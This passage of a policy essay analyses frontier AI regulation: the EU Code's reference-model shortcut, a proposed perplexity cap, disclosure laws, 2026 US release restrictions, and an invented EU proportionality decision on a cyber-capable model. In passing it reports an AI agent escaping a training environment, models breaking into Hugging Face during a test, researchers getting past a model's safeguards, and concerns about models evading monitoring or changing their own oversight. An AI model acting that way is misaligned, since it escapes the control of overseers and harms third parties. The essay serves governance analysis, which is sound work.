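The Code also offers a shortcut for a new model that is no more dangerous than an accepted one. Appendix 2, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, calls the older model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares them separately for each systemic risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

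- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

For that risk, the developer can then skip the independent evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, and it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after the release. This is proportionate in an ordinary case, such as when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that passed every test last month. Repeating the tests would cost a lot and probably reveal little.

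The rule is less convincing when the reference model was never properly tested. A model can qualify as a reference by completing the Code's full assessment, including a report to the AI Office. But it can also qualify if it was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If such a model has an unnoticed dangerous flaw, a new model with the same flaw counts as similarly safe, and its developer doesn't have to give access to the outsiders who might have found the flaw.

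The damage is limited because these models are old. The most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. A much more capable model can't use them as a reference, so today's strongest models must either use a reference that has gone through the full assessment or go through it themselves.

Small increases could still add up if each new model became the reference for the next. After ten increases of 3 percent, a model would score 34 percent above the original reference, though no single step looked material. On a strict reading, the Code rules this out, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment and a model that used the shortcut skipped part of it. But a developer could argue that its model completed everything the Code required in its case. The AI Office should announce that it will apply the strict reading.

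If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer must act sooner if it finds that the newer model's risks are unacceptable, but it may not find this out without the tests it skipped. Six months is also about three times as long as Anthropic took between restricting Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5.

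### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that all frontier developers should share limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

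In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI said that it paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment in September, and that the pause hurt it commercially. A shared limit would spread that burden across all developers. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), commenting on the essay in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

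OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the token that comes next a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. To calculate perplexity, researchers average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities given to the tokens that came next, which gives the loss, and then raise e to the power of the loss. Developers usually calculate the score after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

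Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), describes them.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

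Developers could also evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would get a poor perplexity score because it would predict ordinary English badly. They still think perplexity, as a concrete number, is harder to manipulate than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

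Kaplan still worries that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The limit could then increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise during reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

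Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this also holds for closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit made other kinds of training the only way to improve.

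A cap on perplexity would also be a very broad restriction, because it would hold back a model's abilities in medicine and programming as well as the one kind of help that a virus filter blocks. In the necessity step, a regulator would have to show that nothing narrower would work. That would be difficult for biological weapons, where filters exist, and easier for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's general ability.

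### Publishing a plan and following it

Under a disclosure law, a regulator doesn't have to decide how much safety is enough. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws.

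This approach needs far fewer experts than the EU's. An official who can't judge whether a filter is good enough may still be able to see that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies, as SaferAI did with its scores.

But a company that must keep its promises has a reason to promise little. Anyone with the test records can tell whether it broke a promise that testers will find no serious flaw in 250,000 attempts, but hardly anyone can tell whether it broke a promise to use "appropriate" filters. According to SaferAI's study, it also remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under the Californian law.

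Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI was writing about American law, and the claim would be wrong for the EU, where Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and the Code requires appropriate safeguards. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but the developer can do so without meeting any particular standard. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding a release that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed that ban.

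ARI also says the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI has its own plan to promote, but SaferAI likewise found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Disclosure laws make such changes visible but don't prevent them unless they also set a minimum standard.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

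The US government has also intervened without a published test. Its export controls kept Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026, after the Amazon researchers got past some of its safeguards. According to ARI, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

Even the type of measure was unclear to outsiders. ARI writes that the government "effectively restricted" Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, and in practice created a licensing scheme. TechRadar, however, called Fable "now-banned". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that the administration regularly blocks releases based on "unspecified criteria".

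The best argument for such discretion is speed. When officials first hear that someone has got past a model's safeguards, they can't know whether the flaw is trivial or disastrous. If they had to complete a four-step assessment before acting, attackers could use the model in the meantime. Officials may also have secret intelligence about who is trying to exploit the flaw. These reasons make a halt of a few days easy to defend, and an AI company can quickly restart a model on its own servers.

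A halt of almost three weeks is harder to justify. A regulator applying the necessity test would have asked whether Anthropic could send every cybersecurity request to its weaker model while it built a better filter. Fable 5 already did this with the requests it flagged, so people could have kept using it for other work. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If that is right, a court could ask why the government had singled out this class of models, just as the UK Supreme Court asked why the Treasury had singled out Bank Mellat. The government may have had good answers, but without stated criteria, outsiders couldn't judge them and other developers couldn't learn what to avoid.

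ARI's blueprint would still let named senior officials halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If such an order had come on 12 June, the government would have had to defend it in court from 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned.

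### When rules suit better than principles

Lawyers have long compared specific rules with general principles. A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities with a particular procedure, while a principle might require only that models be safe and secure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI. Rules give developers more certainty than principles and cost less to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit situations where the regulator doesn't know exactly what companies should do.

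Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules over time. They want regulators and outsiders to closely supervise how developers apply the principles. They assume, among other things, that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are still new, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They acknowledge that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

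Some of the assumptions have weakened since 2024. Developers now have filters that outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking, so a regulator could write a fairly specific rule about how to test them. A specific rule would be harder to write for loss of control. SaferAI found that companies mostly describe research directions instead of safeguards against it, and a rule that required one method now could soon be useless.

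The recommendation is also difficult to put into practice, because principles work only if someone supervises their application closely, and the AI Office is short of evaluators. It may therefore need some rules before the science justifies them, to free its experts for the hardest questions.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than principles but less to apply, so rules are the better choice when the same situation occurs often. Frontier releases are rare and differ greatly, which favours judging them case by case. Incident reports, changes to frameworks and tests of filters are more frequent and more alike, so rules suit them better. For example, a rule that developers must keep test records for two years would save the AI Office from arguing with every company about how long to keep them.

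### Fixed limits for the gravest harms

Regulators could set fixed limits for the gravest harms and apply the proportionality test below those limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly sets an upper limit on risk and requires risks below it to be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

For biological weapons, the fixed part could be the if-then rule about novices and filters. A developer whose model reached 80 percent would have to pass the filter test or withhold the model, and could not argue that a good filter costs too much. A model that scored 79 percent would still need safeguards proportionate to its risk, so a developer would gain less by keeping its model just below the threshold. The fixed rule would also partly answer Habermas's objection to balancing, because some protections for the public could no longer be traded off against other interests.

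A fixed limit still needs a justification. In the EU, a company could challenge it as disproportionate, as drug companies challenged the hormone ban in *Fedesa*. The authority would have to show that the limit was suitable and necessary for the whole class of models it covered. It would therefore assess proportionality once, in public and before it knew which company would suffer, instead of for every release.

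The incidents of 2026 show that such limits would need careful drafting. A rule against offering a model while anyone knows a way around its filter would have stopped Fable 5 in June, even if the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. The limit would have to cover only severe flaws, which requires an agreed scale of severity. A limit that applied only to releases would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. ARI's blueprint avoids this gap by covering models that a company uses only internally.

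A fixed limit also requires someone to be able to measure how close a model is to it, so a harm's severity alone does not make it suitable for one. Loss of control is among the most severe risks and the hardest to measure. A regulator could instead fix procedures for it, such as requiring developers to keep complete records of what a model does in testing and forbidding them to let AI systems change their own monitoring without human approval. An inspector could check compliance with these rules, although they would not set an acceptable level of risk. Harmful manipulation is also hard to measure, and its severity varies so much that case-by-case judgement probably suits it better.

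Someone must also be able to change a limit that turns out to be wrong. Under ARI's blueprint, regulators could relax technical requirements as safety science improved, but could never let the public's safety margin fall below its level at the previous review. This stops companies from lobbying for a weaker standard. It could also keep the first margin in place even if it was far larger than the danger justified. The Commission's guidelines on precaution, by contrast, require authorities to revisit such measures as knowledge improves. ARI's only general remedy is that the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and nine years is a very long time to keep a badly chosen limit on AI.

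## What would a reasoned decision on a frontier model look like?

In this invented case, a large AI company wants to release a new model to the public in the EU, running on the company's own servers. In tests without safeguards, the model finds flaws in ordinary business software and writes working attacks that exploit some of them. It would therefore give criminals some help with serious cyberattacks.

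The developer offers a filter that blocks requests that look malicious. But a security consultant and a criminal may both ask the model to search a program for flaws, and the filter lets most such requests through. The AI Office considers three further measures:

- Identity checks for sensitive uses. Only people who have proved who they are could use the new model to look for flaws. A weaker model would answer everyone else's requests of this kind.
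- A staged release. For the first three months, only vetted companies could use the model.
- Refusal. The Commission would require the developer to keep the model off the EU market.

Developers don't need permission to release a model in the EU, so the AI Office may not have time to examine one first. In this case, the developer shares its draft safety report two months early. If a developer released a model without warning, the European Commission might have to act within days. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to block a release urgently if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the AI Act. During an evaluation, the Commission can also demand the model's weights and the same access as the developer's staff. It can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

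### Estimating the damage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage per success. The AI Office's experts use the same method. They expect the model to add 1,000 attackers, who each try five times a year, succeed 8 percent of the time and cause €2.5 million of damage per success. The added damage is therefore €1 billion a year.

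The experts are unsure about all four factors, so they run thousands of simulations with different values. Most results lie between €200 million and €5 billion. Multiplying the four highest values would give a larger figure, but all four are unlikely to be that high at once.

The filter prevents 90 percent of this damage. Every option in the table except refusal includes the filter.

| Option | Yearly cost beyond the filter | Effect on legitimate users | Remaining yearly damage (middle estimate) |
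|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | None | 4 percent of sessions go to a weaker model | €20 million to €500 million (€100 million) |
| Identity checks | €150 million | 1 million people need a check, and 50,000 of them cannot or will not complete it | €8 million to €200 million (€40 million) |
| Staged release | €2 billion, in the first year only | Most users wait three months | €12 million to €300 million (€60 million), in the first year |
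| Refusal | €10 billion | Nobody in the EU can use the model | None from this model |

Some of these inputs resemble published figures. According to Anthropic, the filters on Fable 5 sent fewer than 5 percent of sessions to a weaker model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that automated attacks succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 percent against Claude Opus 4.8. That is a reduction of about 90 percent, but the tasks were mostly simple, and the two models differ in more than their filters. Real damage might also fall by less than the test success rate. US government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, but nobody can convert that description into a percentage.

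The length of the staged release is also realistic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public release came less than three months after its restricted one.

Companies already use identity checks, but their cost is harder to find. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced an expansion of the company's access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists hardware security keys among the items individuals should check. The case assumes that each of the 1 million checks costs €100 in equipment, fees and time, or €100 million in total. Staff and systems cost another €20 million, and the 50,000 people who go without the new functions lose €600 each, or €30 million.

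The remaining inputs are assumptions. The model is worth €10 billion a year to its developer and users in the EU. A three-month delay would lose €2.5 billion of that, but early customers keep a fifth of this value, so the delay costs €2 billion. The staged release prevents 40 percent of the first year's remaining damage, partly because companies repair flaws in the meantime. Identity checks prevent 60 percent of the damage that gets past the filter.

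The damage estimate is also invented, and real estimates are not much more reliable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, their human experts predicted far larger increases in risk than AI models simulating experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

### The Commission's reasons

The developer's risk acceptance criteria allow up to €250 million of damage a year in the EU. The developer compared this limit with the middle estimate for the filter, €100 million, and concluded that it could release the model. The AI Office objects that this safety margin is too small, because the damage could be five times the middle estimate. On the aim, the Commission writes:

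> The Commission wants to protect people and businesses in the EU from serious cyberattacks. For this decision it adopts the developer's limit of €250 million a year, because the likely harm is mainly financial. Testers found that the model gave no useful help with attacks on power grids or hospital equipment. If it had, the Commission would have set a lower limit. Because the estimates are so uncertain, the top of the range must stay within the limit, and with the filter alone it exceeds it.

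Suitability causes little difficulty:

Each measure contributes to the aim. The filter stopped most attacks in testing. Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to use the model to look for flaws, although some will use stolen identities. A staged release would give software companies time to repair flaws before the public gets access. Refusal would prevent all attacks that depend on this model.

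At the necessity step, the developer proposes to monitor accounts and close suspicious ones instead of checking identities. In the AI Office's tests, most attackers had a working attack before the developer closed their account. The Commission answers both the developer's question, whether something lighter would do, and the public's, whether the developer should do more:

> Identity checks are the least burdensome measure that keeps the possible damage within the limit. Closing suspicious accounts comes too late. A staged release would cost more than identity checks and protect people less. Refusal is unnecessary because identity checks are enough. The Commission also considered requiring both identity checks and a staged release. Adding the staged release is not justified, because it would cost €2 billion and prevent only about €16 million of damage, or €80 million at the top of the range.

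For the balancing step, the Commission announced in advance that it would not require a safeguard costing more than five times the damage it prevents, using the middle estimate. EU law doesn't prescribe this figure. The Commission chose a number between the factors of two and ten that British inspectors use for risks to the public under ALARP.

> Identity checks would cost about €150 million a year and prevent about €60 million of damage, so they may well cost more than they save. The Commission still requires them because they could prevent as much as €300 million of damage, and because many victims of cyberattacks gain nothing from the model and never agreed to the risk. Most of the cost, by contrast, falls on the developer and on users who benefit from the model. To reduce the burden, the developer must offer free checks to students and independent researchers.

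The developer may therefore release the model to everyone once the identity checks are in place.

### Where the result turns

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. Its first two columns of figures show the top of the damage range, which must not exceed €250 million. The cost-benefit figure for identity checks uses the middle estimate and must not exceed 5.

| Change | Damage with the filter only | Damage with identity checks | Cost of checks divided by benefit | Result |
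|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €500 million | €200 million | 2.5 | Release with identity checks |
| Highest estimate without safeguards doubles to €10 billion | €1 billion | €400 million | 2.5 | Identity checks are not enough |
| Highest estimate without safeguards halves to €2.5 billion | €250 million | €100 million | 2.5 | Release with identity checks |
| Filter prevents 80 percent of damage | €1 billion | €400 million | 1.3 | Identity checks are not enough |
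| Filter prevents 96 percent of damage | €200 million | €80 million | 6.3 | Release with the filter only |
| Developer has a tenth of the users but the same risk | €500 million | €200 million | 0.6 | Release with identity checks |
| Developer has a tenth of the users and a tenth of the risk | €50 million | €20 million | 5.5 | Release with the filter only |

If the highest risk estimate were doubled, general release would no longer be allowed, because identity checks are not enough once that estimate passes €6.25 billion. If the estimate were halved, the filter alone would meet the limit, but the checks would still be required because they would be worth their cost under the Commission's rule.

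The decision depends on how effective the filter is. If it prevents less than 87.5 percent of the damage, identity checks are not enough, and if it prevents more than 95 percent, they are no longer required. Those thresholds are close together, and the published tests are too rough to show whether a real filter falls below, between or above them. The AI Office should therefore spend more time testing the filter than working out exactly what an identity check costs.

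If identity checks are not enough, the Commission should consider a partial restriction before refusing the whole model. It could let only vetted organisations use the model to look for flaws and let the public use it for other work, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The developer's size alone does not change the result. With a tenth of the users, identity checks would cost €33 million instead of €150 million, but would still prevent €60 million of damage if the same number of criminals used the model. The result changes only if a smaller customer base also means proportionally fewer attacks. That is doubtful, because criminals may prefer a small provider that doesn't check identities. The AI Office could still make compliance easier for a small company. Under the Code, as published by the Future of Life Institute, small and medium-sized companies can submit less detailed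 reports if they lack the capacity for full ones.

The decision also depends on the assumption that identity checks prevent 60 percent of the remaining damage. If they prevented less than half, the top of the range would exceed €250 million. No published figure supports the 60 percent, so this assumption is the weakest part of the Commission's case.

### What the developer could argue on appeal

The developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It could make several arguments:

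- Damage of up to €500 million a year is too small, in an economy the size of the EU's, to count as a systemic risk.
- The Commission has no evidence that identity checks would prevent 60 percent of the damage.
- The experts had already used cautious estimates, so applying the limit to the top of the range counts the same uncertainty twice.
- Competitors offer similar models without identity checks, so criminals will simply switch.

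The meaning of "systemic risk" is a question of law for the judges. The Commission could reply that the risk without safeguards is up to €5 billion a year, and that one tool can help attackers in every member state at once. But the judges might hold that only the risk remaining after the filter counts, which would greatly strengthen the developer's argument.

Under the manifest error standard, the court would not replace the 60 percent with its own figure. But after *Tetra Laval*, the Commission would struggle to defend its decision if the experts' guess were the only evidence on identity checks in its file. Before deciding, it could pay testers to apply under false identities. This would show how many got through, but not how many criminals would give up or use another model.

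The developer would probably lose the argument about double counting if the file shows that the experts gave their best estimates and a separate range. To answer the argument about competitors, the Commission would have to show that the other models are weaker, or that it is asking their developers for the same safeguard.

The court would also examine the procedure. A recital of the AI Act, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before making it. If the Commission wants to impose a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the file.

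The European Commission based its 2026 regulation on provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. If the Commission had urgently blocked the release, the developer could also argue that these provisions don't let the Commission give itself a new power to stop a release.

### A real decision on an Alzheimer's drug

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes detailed reports that the AI Office could use as an example. They describe a drug's benefits, its harms and the uncertainties about each, then explain how the agency's experts weighed them.

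In July 2024, the agency's expert committee recommended refusing lecanemab, a drug that slightly slows Alzheimer's disease, because it considered the benefit too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee recommended approval for a narrower group of patients that excluded people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4, who had the highest risk.

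In the main trial, 12.6 percent of all treated patients had brain swelling, compared with 8.9 percent in the narrower group. After 18 months, patients in the narrower group had worsened by 1.22 points on an 18-point scale if they took the drug, and by 1.75 points if they took a placebo. The committee also required brain scans and a controlled access programme to restrict the drug to the patients it was approved for.

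The committee found an option between refusal and unrestricted approval, and it explained in its published reasons what had changed its mind. It had much better data than the AI Office would have, because researchers had counted both benefits and harms in a trial.

### What the written decision must contain

The Commission's decision on the invented model should include:

- The level of protection and who chose it. The developer proposed the limit of €250 million, the Commission adopted it, and the Commission decided to apply it to the top of the range.
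- The alternatives considered. The Commission should explain why it rejected each one, including the developer's proposal to close suspicious accounts.
- The evidence and its gaps. The decision should give the test results and the range of expert estimates, and admit that nobody has measured how much damage identity checks prevent.
- The reason for the final weighing. The Commission should explain why it is reasonable to spend €150 million to prevent about €60 million of damage, and at what ratio it would have decided differently.
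- A date or event for review. The Commission should review the decision after six months, or sooner if there is a serious incident or if new tests put the filter's effectiveness below 87.5 percent or above 95 percent.

Six months fits the Code, which generally requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least that often. A review could lead to a lighter safeguard or a stricter one. Two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85 percent in testing. When Fable 5.1 turned out to be better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, although it still blocked fewer harmless requests than at Fable 5's launch.
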